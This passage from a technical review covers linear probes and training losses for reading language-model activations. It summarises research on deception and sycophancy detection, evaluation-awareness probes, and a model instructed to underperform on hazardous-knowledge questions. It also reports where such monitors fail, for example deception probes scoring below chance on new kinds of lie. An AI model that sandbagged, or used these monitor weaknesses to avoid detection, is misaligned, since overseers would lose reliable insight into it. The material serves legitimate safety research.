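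The difference of means had the largest effect in 14 of the 16 comparisons on the four truth datasets, counting the reverse test, which turns true statements false. The gap was much smaller in the larger model.

The direction in the last row steers almost as well as the one for cities, even though its training data contain no factual claims, only text that ends in a likely or an unlikely word. Truth and likelihood have a correlation of 0.95 in the translation statements, so a strong effect does not show that a direction represents truth.

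The scaling may also favour the difference of means. Marks and Tegmark scale each vector so that adding it to the average false statement produces the same probe score as the average true statement. In the two-entry example, the difference-of-means vector becomes (2, 0), which moves one class mean onto the other. The discriminant vector becomes (1.22, −0.98), which is shorter and moves the mean from (−1, 0) to (0.22, −0.98). Logistic regression may steer less well partly because its scaled vector is shorter.

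A difference of means can also separate inputs well and fail to steer. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) used one to detect whether Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was reading a test prompt or a real user's request. The simplest training set pairs the answers "Yes" and "No" to questions about whether the model is being evaluated. The probe trained on it had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions and 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length. Across six training sets, the best probes ranged from 0.642 to 0.829. These figures are probably slightly too high, because the team picked the best of 80 layers on the same test data.

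They then told the model to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with the probe directions recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. They suggest that the model does not use this representation when it underperforms.

### Recent comparisons on deception and other behaviours

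*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared logistic regression with the difference of means on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for three behaviours. On real conversations that differed in how much was at stake, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.774 and the difference of means had 0.737, with both methods averaging their scores over all tokens. Logistic regression also did best on deception, with an AUROC of 0.722 on two new test sets combined.

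For sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false claim, the best detector on new data was the difference of means at the last token (0.879). The sycophantic and candid replies differ mainly in their final words, so averaging over tokens weakens the difference. On held-out data from the training topics, the two methods scored almost the same at that token (0.976 and 0.975), so the choice of token probably matters more here than the objective.

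Bajwa and Poesio's steering results depend on how the effect is measured. For high-stakes conversations, steering with the difference of means changed the model's yes-or-no judgement of a text by 1.34 on the scale used above, compared with 0.32 for logistic regression. But when the model wrote new replies under steering, there was hardly any change in a second model's ratings of how strongly the replies showed the behaviour. For sycophancy, the two measures changed in opposite directions at one steering strength. The comparison covers only one model, and they chose the layers using the difference of means, which gives that method a slight advantage.

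Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested more distant transfer in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. They trained probes on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B with 1,000 labelled honest and deceptive answers, and tested them on four other kinds of lie. The table gives AUROCs at layers 20% and 66% of the way through the model.

| Kind of lie | Logistic regression, 20% | Difference of means, 20% | Logistic regression, 66% | Difference of means, 66% |
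|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity in a game | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Choosing a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

Logistic regression averages 0.47 and the difference of means 0.41, both worse than chance. Logistic regression has a clear advantage only on the identity game. In the last row, both methods rank most honest answers as more deceptive than the lies, so switching from one objective to the other would not fix the problem. The paper reports no significance tests, so the small differences are weak evidence that either method is better.

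*How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) also reports higher accuracy for logistic regression than for the difference of means on ordinary true and false statements. Across the comparisons, logistic regression is modestly better at detection, but this advantage is unreliable when the test data change. The evidence that the difference of means steers better is stronger for a model's judgements than for its behaviour.

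### Ranking more than two options

Some concepts come in degrees, and a builder may know the order of several items instead of two. *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* (Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) adapts CCS to rankings. The method puts each item in its own prompt, such as one about the size of a country, and the probe gives the item a score s between 0 and 1. Ranking N items this way takes N runs of the language model. Prompting with every pair takes on the order of N² runs and can produce cycles, with A above B, B above C and C above A. Sorting by a single score per item prevents these cycles.

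They build on three standard losses:

- The margin loss is max(0, s_B − s_A + m) when A should rank above B. With m = 0.2, scores of 0.7 and 0.6 give a loss of 0.1, and any gap of at least 0.2 gives zero.
- The triplet loss compares distances from a third item C. If C should be closer to A than to B, the loss is max(0, |s_C − s_A| − |s_C − s_B| + m).
- The ordinal loss uses one weight vector and a separate bias for each rank. The outputs answer a series of yes-or-no questions, so the third of four ranks has the target (1, 1, 1, 0).

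Margin losses stop widening the gap between the two scores once it is large enough, whereas the pairwise logistic loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Content shared by the pair cancels less completely in Stoehr and colleagues' margin loss, because they apply the sigmoid before subtracting. Logits of 0.5 and −0.5 give a gap of 0.24. If shared content raises both logits by 3, the gap shrinks to 0.05, although the logits still differ by 1. Computing the margin on the raw logits would avoid this.

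When the order is unknown, Stoehr and colleagues take the smaller of the margin losses for the two possible orders, and do the same for triplets. Their unsupervised ordinal loss instead encourages each rank to have one item and each output to be near 0 or 1. On six datasets, these probes usually beat prompting for two small models, DeBERTa and GPT-2, and the triplet version was best on average. The gap was narrower for MPT-7B. The scoring counts a completely reversed ranking as correct, which would be unnecessary if the order were known. They used the standard losses with known orders mainly as a ceiling. When they trained on some rankings and tested on others, the unsupervised probes scored not far below that ceiling.

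### Why a known order is still a weak label

When a builder makes pairs from honest and deceptive instructions, the builder knows for certain only which instruction the model received, not whether the model followed it, as the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues showed. Even when the model obeys, the two members of a pair differ in both behaviour and instruction, and the instruction is the more reliable difference.

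Suppose deception changes one entry by 2 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 across pairs, while the wording of the instruction changes another by 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference of means gives them weights of 2 and 1. If the differences are normally distributed and uncorrelated, the pairwise logistic loss gives weights in the ratio 2 to 100, because it divides each average difference by its variance. A loss that removes everything the pair shares can therefore still put most of the weight on the wording of the instruction.

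Question pairs with the answers "Yes" and "No" have less of this problem. If "Yes" is the correct answer in half of the pairs, the effect of the word averages out once each pair is ordered by which answer is true. The effect of an instruction to deceive does not average out, because the instruction always belongs to the same member of the pair.

Bajwa and Poesio tried to limit the confound by reading activations only from the reply. In each training pair, one system prompt describes the assistant as honest and the other describes it as deceptive, and both are followed by the same unfinished statement of fact. Since the reply's words are identical, the probe cannot infer the label from them. But the activations of later tokens can still contain information about the earlier instruction, so the probe may detect that the model was told to lie rather than that it is lying.

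The results on their two deception test sets are consistent with this worry. In the first set, the reply is identical in both versions, and only the situation described in the system prompt makes it deceptive. Four of the five probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on this set. In the second, the situation is the same but the replies differ, and the best probe reached 0.706. However, the first set does not repeat the training instruction, so the probes must detect something more general than its wording. Bajwa and Poesio cite a logistic regression probe that reached 0.964 on the second set with a 70-billion-parameter model, so the low score may partly reflect their use of a smaller model.

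A probe could score well on their sycophancy data by detecting only whether a reply agrees with the user. Of the candid replies in training, 29% agree with a user who is right. Such a probe would score every sycophantic reply above the 71% of candid replies that disagree and equal to the rest, for an AUROC of about 0.86. If the mathematics test set has a similar mix, the best score of 0.879 is barely higher than such a probe would get. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they did not test for this shortcut.

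Deceptive and honest versions can also differ in how artificial they seem. When Nguyen and colleagues applied their evaluation probe to scripted conversations, the deceptive ones tended to look more like tests than the honest ones. A deception probe trained on such pairs could learn to detect tests.

A text-only classifier helps rule out the simplest shortcuts. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) compares its probes with logistic regression on word frequencies. For the smallest Gemma 3 model, the activation probe's AUROC was 0.999, a reported 0.442 higher than the text classifier's. Word choice therefore explains little of the result, but a probe that detects the instruction through the activations would also pass this test.

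A builder can instead label each reply by whether it is actually deceptive and discard pairs in which the model ignored its instruction. A person or another model has to supply those labels, which will also contain errors.

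## Objectives for noisy labels from a weaker source

How much wrong labels harm a probe depends on how the loss penalizes disagreement with a label and on the pattern of the label errors.

### Random errors

Suppose a labeller flips each label at random with probability r, where r is below one half. If a statement with a given activation is true with probability p, its label is 1 with probability

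(1 − r)p + r(1 − p) = (1 − 2r)p + r.

If the weaker source flips each label with the same probability r, cross-entropy is lowest on average when the probe outputs (1 − r)p + r(1 − p), where p is the probability that the correct label is positive. At r = 0.2, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.74 and one of 0.3 becomes 0.38. The fitted value minus one half is (1 − 2r)(p − 1/2), which has the same sign as p − 1/2 when r < 1/2. Decisions at a threshold of one half and the ranking of examples therefore stay the same, and only calibration gets worse.

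The difference of means is just as robust. With balanced classes, if a share r of each labelled group belongs to the other class, the difference becomes (1 − 2r)(μ+ − μ−), which has the same direction but is shorter. At r = 0.2 it has 60% of its original length, while the sampling noise stays about the same, so estimating the direction equally well takes about 1/0.6² ≈ 2.8 times as many examples as with clean labels. A probe with more weights than examples can also memorise individual flipped labels unless a weight penalty or early stopping prevents it.

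Unequal error rates between the two classes shift the threshold. If a labeller misses 40% of deceptive replies at random but never flags an honest one, the fitted value is 0.6p, where p is the true probability that the reply is deceptive. This exceeds 0.5 only when p is above 0.83. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 corrects this, but choosing that value requires knowing the miss rate.

### Errors that the probe can predict

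A weak model makes more errors on some inputs than on others, so the label error rate r depends on the input. Where r exceeds one half, the fitted decision is wrong.

Suppose an activation has one entry for whether a statement is true and another for whether people commonly believe it. The two agree on 80% of statements, and the labeller labels as true whatever people commonly believe. The labels are then 80% accurate, the same as with random flips at r = 0.2. A probe that uses the belief entry can predict every label and push its loss towards zero, while the best probe that uses only the truth entry has a loss of 0.50. With random flips, 0.50 is the lowest loss that any probe can reach on new data. Cross-entropy therefore leads to a probe for truth when the errors are random and a probe for common belief when the labeller follows common belief, although the labels are equally accurate.

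Burns and colleagues (2023) showed this with linear probes on a model's frozen activations for a set of science questions. They trained a weak probe on 10,000 examples, using only the first k entries of each activation. The weak probe then labelled 13,000 more examples to train a second probe, which used all the entries and could therefore reproduce the first probe's labels exactly. The second probe was hardly more accurate than the first, and it agreed with the weak labels much more often than those labels were correct.

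When the team instead flipped correct labels at random until they were equally inaccurate, the second probe became substantially more accurate than its labels. In a third version, they randomly flipped some of the labels from a weak probe with 300 entries. The second probe was about as accurate as that weak probe, so it averaged out the random flips but kept the weak probe's own errors.

The pattern of errors also mattered when the team trained whole models. When the longest prompts had the wrong labels, the model learned the errors quickly. With the same number of random errors, its accuracy often improved throughout training.

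### Linear probes trained on a weaker model's labels

The usual measure in these experiments is the performance gap recovered,

(student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor),

where the ceiling is the same student trained on correct labels. It is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor and 1 if the wrong labels cost nothing.

Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, to label 40,000 photographs. They then used these labels to train linear probes on two frozen networks that had learned from images without labels. One probe reached 60.7% accuracy against a ceiling of 63.7%, and the other reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%. The probes recovered 58% and 42%, respectively, of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and their ceilings.

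For language tasks, the team trained linear probes on frozen models of many sizes, using labels from probes on smaller models. The results resembled those of whole-model training, though accuracy was lower. Even with correct labels, linear probes on the final activations averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for training the whole model. Training the model on weak labels and then fitting a probe with correct labels gave 78%. Training on weak labels can thus make the correct answer easier to read from the activations, but fitting the probe here still required correct labels.

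*Weak to strong*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, reports less success with probes. EleutherAI fine-tuned Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor, then trained logistic regression to predict its labels from frozen activations in the middle layer of Llama 3 8B. On many datasets, these probes did much worse than a fine-tuned Llama, but occasionally they did better. Using other layers or stronger penalties on the weights did not clearly help. Using the probes to discard the 10% of labels they disagreed with most, or to relabel the data for fine-tuning, did not clearly help either.

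The two sets of results may differ because the supervisors were different. A fine-tuned supervisor can use information that no linear probe can read, so its performance may already be near or above the best a linear probe can reach. In Burns and colleagues' experiments on language tasks, the supervisor was also a linear probe.

### The auxiliary confidence loss

The best-known loss for weak labels comes from the same 2023 paper. It adds a second cross-entropy term that uses the student's own prediction, rounded to 0 or 1, as the label. For a student output p and a weak label y, the loss is

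L = (1 − α) CE(p, y) + α CE(p, ŷ),

where ŷ is 1 if p exceeds a threshold t and 0 otherwise. CE(p, y) is the cross-entropy of output p against label y, and α sets how much weight the student's own prediction gets. This is a close relative of entropy minimisation.

Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so the two terms combine into one:

L = CE(p, (1 − α)y + αŷ).

The student therefore trains on an average of the weak label and its own rounded answer. Suppose the weak label is 0, the student outputs 0.8, and α is 0.5. If the threshold is below 0.8, the rounded answer is 1 and the target is 0.5. The gradient with respect to the logit is the output minus the target. This is 0.3, compared with 0.8 for plain cross-entropy, so training still pushes the output down, but less strongly.

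The formula has the same effect when the student is wrong. Suppose the weak label is 1, which is correct, but the student outputs 0.4 and the threshold is 0.5. Plain cross-entropy gives a gradient of −0.6, which moves the output up. With α = 0.5, the target is 0.5 and the gradient shrinks to −0.1. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 and the gradient is +0.15, so training moves the output further from the correct label. If nothing else changed, the output would settle at 0.25. In practice, all the examples share the same weights, so training on the others may still raise this output above the threshold.

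Burns and colleagues reduce this danger in two further ways. They raise α from 0 to its maximum over the first 20% of training, so the student learns from the labels before its own answers affect the loss. This gradual increase is essential for a new probe, whose first outputs are arbitrary. They also limit α to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

They also set the threshold t so that exactly half of each batch lies above it. If four outputs are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, a threshold of 0.5 would round them all to 1, and the student could drift towards giving the same answer every time. The adaptive threshold rounds the first two to 1 and the others to 0. Like centring in CCS, this assumes balanced classes. If only 10% of a monitor's training examples are positive, at least 40% of the rounded labels will be wrong. For unbalanced data, they recommend estimating the proportion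 of positives from the weak labels. In their tests, the adaptive threshold usually made little difference but helped a great deal in a few cases.

### How well the confidence loss works

The main results come from training whole models on 22 language tasks. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, a version of GPT-4, the confidence loss raised the median gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller students it did slightly worse than plain cross-entropy. The team mentions positive early results with linear probes but gives no figures. Simpler rewards for confidence, such as adding −(p − 0.5)² to the loss, also helped in preliminary probe experiments, except when the classes were very unbalanced.

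The confidence loss seems to work for the intended reason. Students trained with it agreed less often with their supervisors, mainly because they copied fewer of their supervisors' errors. It also made it less important when training stopped. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, choosing the stopping point with correct labels instead of weak ones would have increased the gap recovered by 15 percentage points with plain cross-entropy, but by only about 5 with the confidence loss.

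The confidence loss gives little protection when the student can easily copy the weak labels. Burns and colleagues added the weak supervisor's answer to each prompt, so the student could match the labels by reading it. The average performance gap recovered fell to 0.2% with plain cross-entropy and 4.6% with the confidence loss. This is an extreme case, but large language models probably represent what people tend to believe, so a probe on their activations could copy human errors in a similar way.

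EleutherAI tested the confidence loss by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights throughout the network. The loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of 21 informative datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). This is consistent with the original result, which also showed little benefit for models of about this size.

The team then tried to improve on it:

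- They used the student's unrounded predictions in the second term, which turns it into an entropy penalty.
- They trained only on examples about which the student was still unsure.
- They relabelled the data with the trained student and trained a fresh copy on the new labels, twice in succession.

None of these was consistently better. EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training on weak labels may already bring out nearly all the knowledge of the tasks in a model of this size.

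### Losses that discount strong disagreement

Other losses keep the label unchanged but alter how strongly it affects the student. The table compares them for a weak label of y = 0.1. The two middle columns give the gradient with respect to the logit when the student outputs 0.8 and 0.99. The last column gives the output the student would settle at if trained on a single example, starting from 0.8.

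| Loss | Formula | Gradient at 0.8 | Gradient at 0.99 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p) | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.1 |
| Auxiliary confidence, α = 0.5 | Cross-entropy with target 0.5y + 0.5ŷ | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | (1 − s^q)/q | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Reverse cross-entropy | −p ln y − (1 − p) ln(1 − y) | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Reverse KL | p ln(p/y) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − y)) | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.1 |
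| Product target | Cross-entropy with target py/(py + (1 − p)(1 − y)) | 0.49 | 0.07 | 0 |

Generalised cross-entropy, which Zhang and Sabuncu proposed in 2018, is the loss (1 − s^q)/q, where s is the probability that the student gives to the labelled class. Here the label is rounded to 0, and s is 0.2 in one case and 0.01 in the other. The loss approaches ordinary cross-entropy as q approaches zero and equals 1 − s at q = 1.

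Plain cross-entropy produces the largest gradient when the probe confidently disagrees with the weak label. With the last four losses, a confident disagreement has almost no effect on the weights. This helps if the label is wrong, but it also preserves the probe's confident mistakes. A new probe outputs about 0.5 everywhere, so its first steps follow the weak labels even with these losses. They can therefore help only if the probe learns the intended concept before it learns the weak supervisor's errors.

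Burns and colleagues tried two of these losses when training whole models. Generalised cross-entropy did not improve on ordinary cross-entropy. The product target, which multiplies the weak model's probability by the student's, beat ordinary cross-entropy on two language tasks but did much worse than the confidence loss. The product target's gradient is nearly equal to that of reverse cross-entropy when the weak labels are close to 0.5.

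### Reverse cross-entropy and reverse KL

The reverse losses swap the roles of the label and the student's output. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In the usual forward direction, it differs from cross-entropy only by a constant that doesn't affect training. The reverse KL in the table equals reverse cross-entropy minus the entropy of the student's output.

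The choice of loss matters when the probe cannot distinguish between several examples and must give them all the same output. Suppose four such examples have weak labels of 0.95, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3. Cross-entropy is lowest at their average, 0.46, so the probe classifies them as negative. Reverse KL averages the logits instead, which gives an output of 0.525, so the probe classifies them as positive. Reverse cross-entropy pushes the output to 1, because the positive logit is larger than the three negative ones combined. Under both reverse losses, one confident label can outweigh several doubtful ones. This is sensible if the weak model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, but harmful if its confident labels are wrong.

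Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, tested these losses by fine-tuning models to predict which of two replies people would prefer. They used 4,000 weakly labelled comparisons for each of two datasets, one about harmlessness and one about helpfulness, and ran each experiment with three random seeds. With GPT-2 models, reverse KL beat forward KL in all 12 combinations of supervisor, student and dataset, and reverse cross-entropy matched or beat the ordinary version in 10. With Pythia models, the reverse losses did better in only 7 of 12. Yao and colleagues suggest that the Pythia supervisors made less noisy predictions, leaving less room for improvement.

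The weighting in the four-label example seems a better explanation than theirs, which is that forward KL makes a student match the teacher's whole distribution, including unreliable probabilities for unlikely classes, whereas reverse KL concentrates on the most likely class. Their tasks have only two classes, so there are no other classes to ignore. They warn that reverse KL may amplify extreme noise.

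Reverse losses need soft labels because the formula contains the logarithm of zero if a person's label is exactly 0 or 1. Replacing these labels with 0.01 and 0.99 avoids this, but reverse cross-entropy then becomes approximately a multiple of the absolute error |y − p| and loses the advantage of weighting labels by confidence.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, make labels nearly uninformative by shrinking each one towards one half, for example from 0.9 to 0.54. When the student's output is 0.5, cross-entropy and reverse cross-entropy push it up about equally. Cross-entropy stops at 0.54, but reverse cross-entropy continues to 1, so in theory the shrinking doesn't change the output it favours. In their fine-tuning experiments, students trained with reverse cross-entropy stayed accurate even when the labels were a thousandth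 of their original distance from one half, while the accuracy of those trained with cross-entropy fell sharply.

They therefore propose confidence-adaptive cross-entropy, which uses the reverse loss when the weak label's confidence is below a cutoff and the ordinary loss otherwise. A hyperparameter sets the share of labels that count as low-confidence. An older alternative, symmetric cross-entropy, adds the two losses with fixed weights:

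λ₁ × reverse cross-entropy + λ₂ × cross-entropy.

Xu and colleagues compared five losses by fully fine-tuning GPT-2 and Qwen models on the same kinds of preference data. The table shows each loss's average accuracy over six pairs of supervisor and student.

| Loss | Harmlessness (%) | Helpfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 95.2 | 67.4 |
| Reverse cross-entropy | 94.9 | 68.0 |
| Auxiliary confidence | 95.2 | 68.0 |
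| Confidence-adaptive | 95.5 | 68.4 |
| Symmetric | 95.3 | 68.7 |

In all 12 comparisons, one of the two combined losses was best or tied for best. The differences were small, though, and reverse cross-entropy alone did worse than ordinary cross-entropy on harmlessness for all three Qwen pairs. The largest improvement was on helpfulness with Qwen-1.8B supervising Qwen-14B, where accuracy rose from 66.0% with cross-entropy to 69.2% with the confidence-adaptive loss. Neither comparison included a linear probe on frozen activations.

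### Using weak labels selectively

A more direct approach is to keep only the labels that seem reliable. Burns and colleagues trained students on the 5% to 20% of examples in each class that the weak model labeled most confidently. This helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but not once accuracy reached 70% to 80%, possibly because a weak model is most confident on easy examples, which leave out much of the task.

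Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, base the selection on the student's knowledge instead. They train the student to predict whether it can answer a question correctly, using a separate dataset with known answers. If this predicted probability is above 0.8, the student's own answer becomes the training label. Otherwise the weak label remains, but they adjust it slightly towards the labels of similar examples:

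new label = 0.9 × weak label + 0.1 × weighted average of the other labels in the batch.

Examples with more similar final-layer activations get more weight in the average. The method uses activations to correct the labels, but it then trains the whole model.

The table shows the accuracy of Qwen-14B with two different supervisors. SciQ contains science questions, BoolQ contains yes-no questions about a passage, and CosmosQA contains questions that need common sense.

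| Training | SciQ, GPT-2 labels (%) | BoolQ, GPT-2 labels (%) | CosmosQA, GPT-2 labels (%) | SciQ, Qwen-1.8B labels (%) | BoolQ, Qwen-1.8B labels (%) | CosmosQA, Qwen-1.8B labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor alone | 64.7 | 64.9 | 67.2 | 83.8 | 78.9 | 79.1 |
| Cross-entropy | 77.9 | 65.9 | 72.0 | 88.1 | 80.9 | 81.4 |
| Auxiliary confidence | 82.2 | 62.2 | 73.4 | 89.5 | 82.5 | 81.3 |
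| Product target | 81.6 | 61.0 | 73.4 | 89.4 | 82.5 | 83.0 |
| Reverse KL | 78.5 | 66.3 | 74.1 | 88.6 | 82.6 | 82.5 |
| Selective labels | 83.3 | 68.6 | 75.1 | 90.6 | 83.4 | 83.9 |
| Correct labels | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.7 | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.7 |

Selective labelling was best in every column, but unlike the other losses, it had the advantage of learning from correct answers on another dataset. With Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor, its average accuracy was 86.0%, compared with 83.4% for plain cross-entropy. The average fell to 84.5% without the prediction of what the student knows and to 85.5% without the adjustment of weak labels.

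Rewarding a student's own answers can make it less accurate. In the column for BoolQ with GPT-2 labels, students trained with the confidence loss or the product target were less accurate than the weak supervisor, while those trained with plain cross-entropy were more accurate than it. Perhaps the students' early answers were too poor to reinforce. On SciQ, where GPT-2's labels were equally inaccurate, the same two losses beat cross-entropy by about four points. The accuracy of the weak labels is therefore not enough to predict which loss will work.

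### When a student can outperform its teacher

A student can become more accurate than the teacher it is trained to copy if it is unable to copy the teacher's errors. Suppose each input in a group is true with probability 0.8. The teacher outputs 0.9 for half of the inputs and 0.5 for the rest, for reasons that cannot be recovered from the student's activations. The student has to give them all the same output, so it learns the average, 0.7. Measured against the true probability, the average squared error is 0.05 for the teacher and 0.01 for the student. The difference, 0.04, equals the average squared disagreement between them.

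Charikar and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2024. Suppose the truth is among the functions the student can learn, and these functions form a convex set, meaning one that contains the average of any two of its members. Then the student's squared error is at most the teacher's error minus the disagreement between the two, called the misfit. The result resembles Pythagoras' theorem, with the student as the point in its set closest to the teacher.

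Mulgund and Pabbaraju extended the result in 2025 to Bregman divergences, a family of error measures defined by

D(x, y) = φ(x) − φ(y) − ∇φ(y)·(x − y)

for a strictly convex function φ. Choosing φ(x) = x² gives the squared error (x − y)², and another choice gives KL divergence. Yao and colleagues independently derived the version for students trained with reverse KL:

KL(truth, student) ≤ KL(truth, teacher) − KL(student, teacher).

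They present this as a guarantee for training only the last linear layer, which is essentially linear probing. But Xu and colleagues point out that the softmax makes the set of possible students non-convex. A sigmoid does too. The average of a sigmoid that rises at −5 and one that rises at 5 has a flat step in the middle, which no single sigmoid has. The guarantee therefore doesn't strictly apply to an ordinary probe.

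A similar result does hold for an ordinary probe trained with plain cross-entropy. At the minimum of the loss, the gap between the teacher's output and the probe's output is uncorrelated with every entry of the activation. If the true probability is itself a sigmoid of a weighted sum of the entries, one can deduce that, with unlimited data,

KL(probe, truth) = KL(teacher, truth) − KL(teacher, probe).

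In the example of truth and common belief, the probe can reproduce the teacher exactly, so KL(teacher, probe) is zero and the probe does not improve on the teacher. It improves a lot when the teacher's errors are random, because it cannot reproduce them. Reverse KL is therefore not the only objective with a guarantee of this kind, and no such guarantee helps against errors that the probe can copy.

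Xu and colleagues remove the need for convexity by averaging over repeated training runs. In their version, the student's expected error is at most the teacher's error minus the misfit, plus a remainder. The remainder vanishes if the student matches the average of all the teachers that could have produced it. In a regression example, they prove that making the student large enough eliminates the remainder while the misfit stays positive. Their fine-tuning experiments are consistent with this, since students trained on the averaged predictions of several weak teachers had a lower test loss than students trained on the predictions of a single teacher.

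A student can also improve on its teacher only as much as their disagreement allows. Yao and colleagues prove that the student's error is at least the teacher's error minus a constant times the square root of the KL divergence between the two models' predictions. Training on weak labels nevertheless rewards the student for matching the teacher. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes from similar bounds that the weak model should be accurate and well calibrated, and that training should stop before the student overfits to the weak labels.

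Another line of theory explains how correct labels can override wrong ones nearby. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) bases its guarantees on expansion conditions, which roughly require that wrongly labelled inputs have enough correctly labelled neighbours and that the student gives similar answers to neighbouring inputs. If a labeller gets four of five paraphrases right, a student that treats all five alike will usually correct the fifth. But suppose a language model labels transcripts for deception and misses every lie told in a polite tone. If polite lies are close to polite honest replies in activation space and far from blunt lies, the polite lies and their neighbours will all be labelled "honest", and the probe will learn to miss those lies too.

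## When a low loss identifies the wrong concept

In the COPA data, the direction with the strongest contrast tracked sentiment rather than plausibility. Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that the CCS loss does not favour truth over any other way of sorting the questions.

### Two theorems

Take any rule h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, even a list of coin flips. Define a probe that outputs h for the "Yes" version of a question and 1 − h for the "No" version. Then

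consistency term = (h + (1 − h) − 1)² = 0

confidence term = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0,

because either h or 1 − h is always zero. The probe's final answer equals h. Every classification of the questions therefore has a probe with zero loss.

A sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so the second theorem covers probes with any loss value. The construction starts with a trained probe and any target classification g. It keeps the probe's two outputs where its answer agrees with g, and replaces each output p with 1 − p where it disagrees. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, which changes the answer from "Yes" (0.85) to "No" (0.15).

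Replacing p with 1 − p leaves a pair's symmetric loss unchanged, as with the sign-reversed probe discussed earlier. The consistency term squares a number whose sign has flipped, and the confidence term takes the smallest of the same four numbers. The new probe therefore has the same loss as the original on every question but gives the answers in g.

### What a linear probe can fit

Both theorems allow the probe to be any function. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge proving only that such probes exist, not that they can be linear or that training would find them.

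With the usual amount of data, however, a linear probe can reproduce almost any marking of the pairs with almost no loss. For 600 pairs of activations with 4,096 entries each, some weight vector can generally give the activations any logits that average zero among the "Yes" versions and among the "No" versions, as centring requires. Any marking with 300 "Yes" answers and 300 "No" answers meets this condition if the logits are 5 and −5 for half of the pairs and −5 and 5 for the rest. The loss is then below 0.0001. There are about 2^595 such markings. Uneven markings also work if the logits differ in size. For example, 400 logits of 5 and 200 of −10 average zero.

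Activations with 1,024 entries leave the probe almost as much freedom. As calculated earlier, at least 424 independent directions make all 600 pairs perfectly consistent. Within the space they span, the probe only has to give each of the 600 differences the right sign, and scaling up its weights then pushes the loss towards zero. A linear probe can usually produce nearly every pattern of signs when the number of points is well below twice the number of dimensions, and here there are 600 points against a threshold of 848.

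With far more training pairs, a linear probe could no longer fit random labels. It could still fit any feature that the model represents linearly and that has opposite values within each pair, so more data would not single out truth.

Since so many probes have almost no loss, the factors described earlier determine which one training produces. These are the salience of each feature, any penalty on the weights and the starting point, and none of them depends on which feature represents truth.

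### Distractors in the prompt

Farquhar and colleagues also tested which features the methods find in practice. They used IMDb film reviews, BoolQ and topic-sorted descriptions from DBpedia, with activations from T5-11B, its instruction-tuned version T5-FLAN-XXL, and Chinchilla-70B. They compared CCS, CRC-TPC and k-means, using 50 random seeds for each. K-means splits the differences within pairs into two clusters.

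In the first experiment, a random half of the prompts ended with "Banana" and the rest ended with "Shed". With Chinchilla on film reviews, CCS, CRC-TPC and k-means all did well on the original prompts, but their accuracy on sentiment fell to about 50% on the modified ones. CRC-TPC and k-means mostly separated "Banana" from "Shed". The CCS probes fell into two groups, and many identified the added word with 100% accuracy. On DBpedia, CRC-TPC and k-means still found the correct answers with Chinchilla, presumably because the answers were more prominent than the added word.

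This result is puzzling because both members of a pair end in the same added word, so a probe that only detected "Banana" would give them the same output, which the consistency term penalises. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation based on evidence that models also represent combinations of features. Suppose one entry of the activation is 1 for "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed", and −1 for the other two combinations. This entry has opposite signs within every pair. Centring does not remove it, because it is 1 for half of the "positive" versions and −1 for the other half. A probe that reads this entry is the probe of the first theorem, with h indicating "Banana".

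In the second experiment, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion of the review from Alice, described as an expert whose answers everyone copies. With Chinchilla, all three methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's sentiment poorly. T5-FLAN-XXL showed a similar pattern only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes could be detecting whether Alice's word and the candidate answer are the same, rather than a representation of her opinion.

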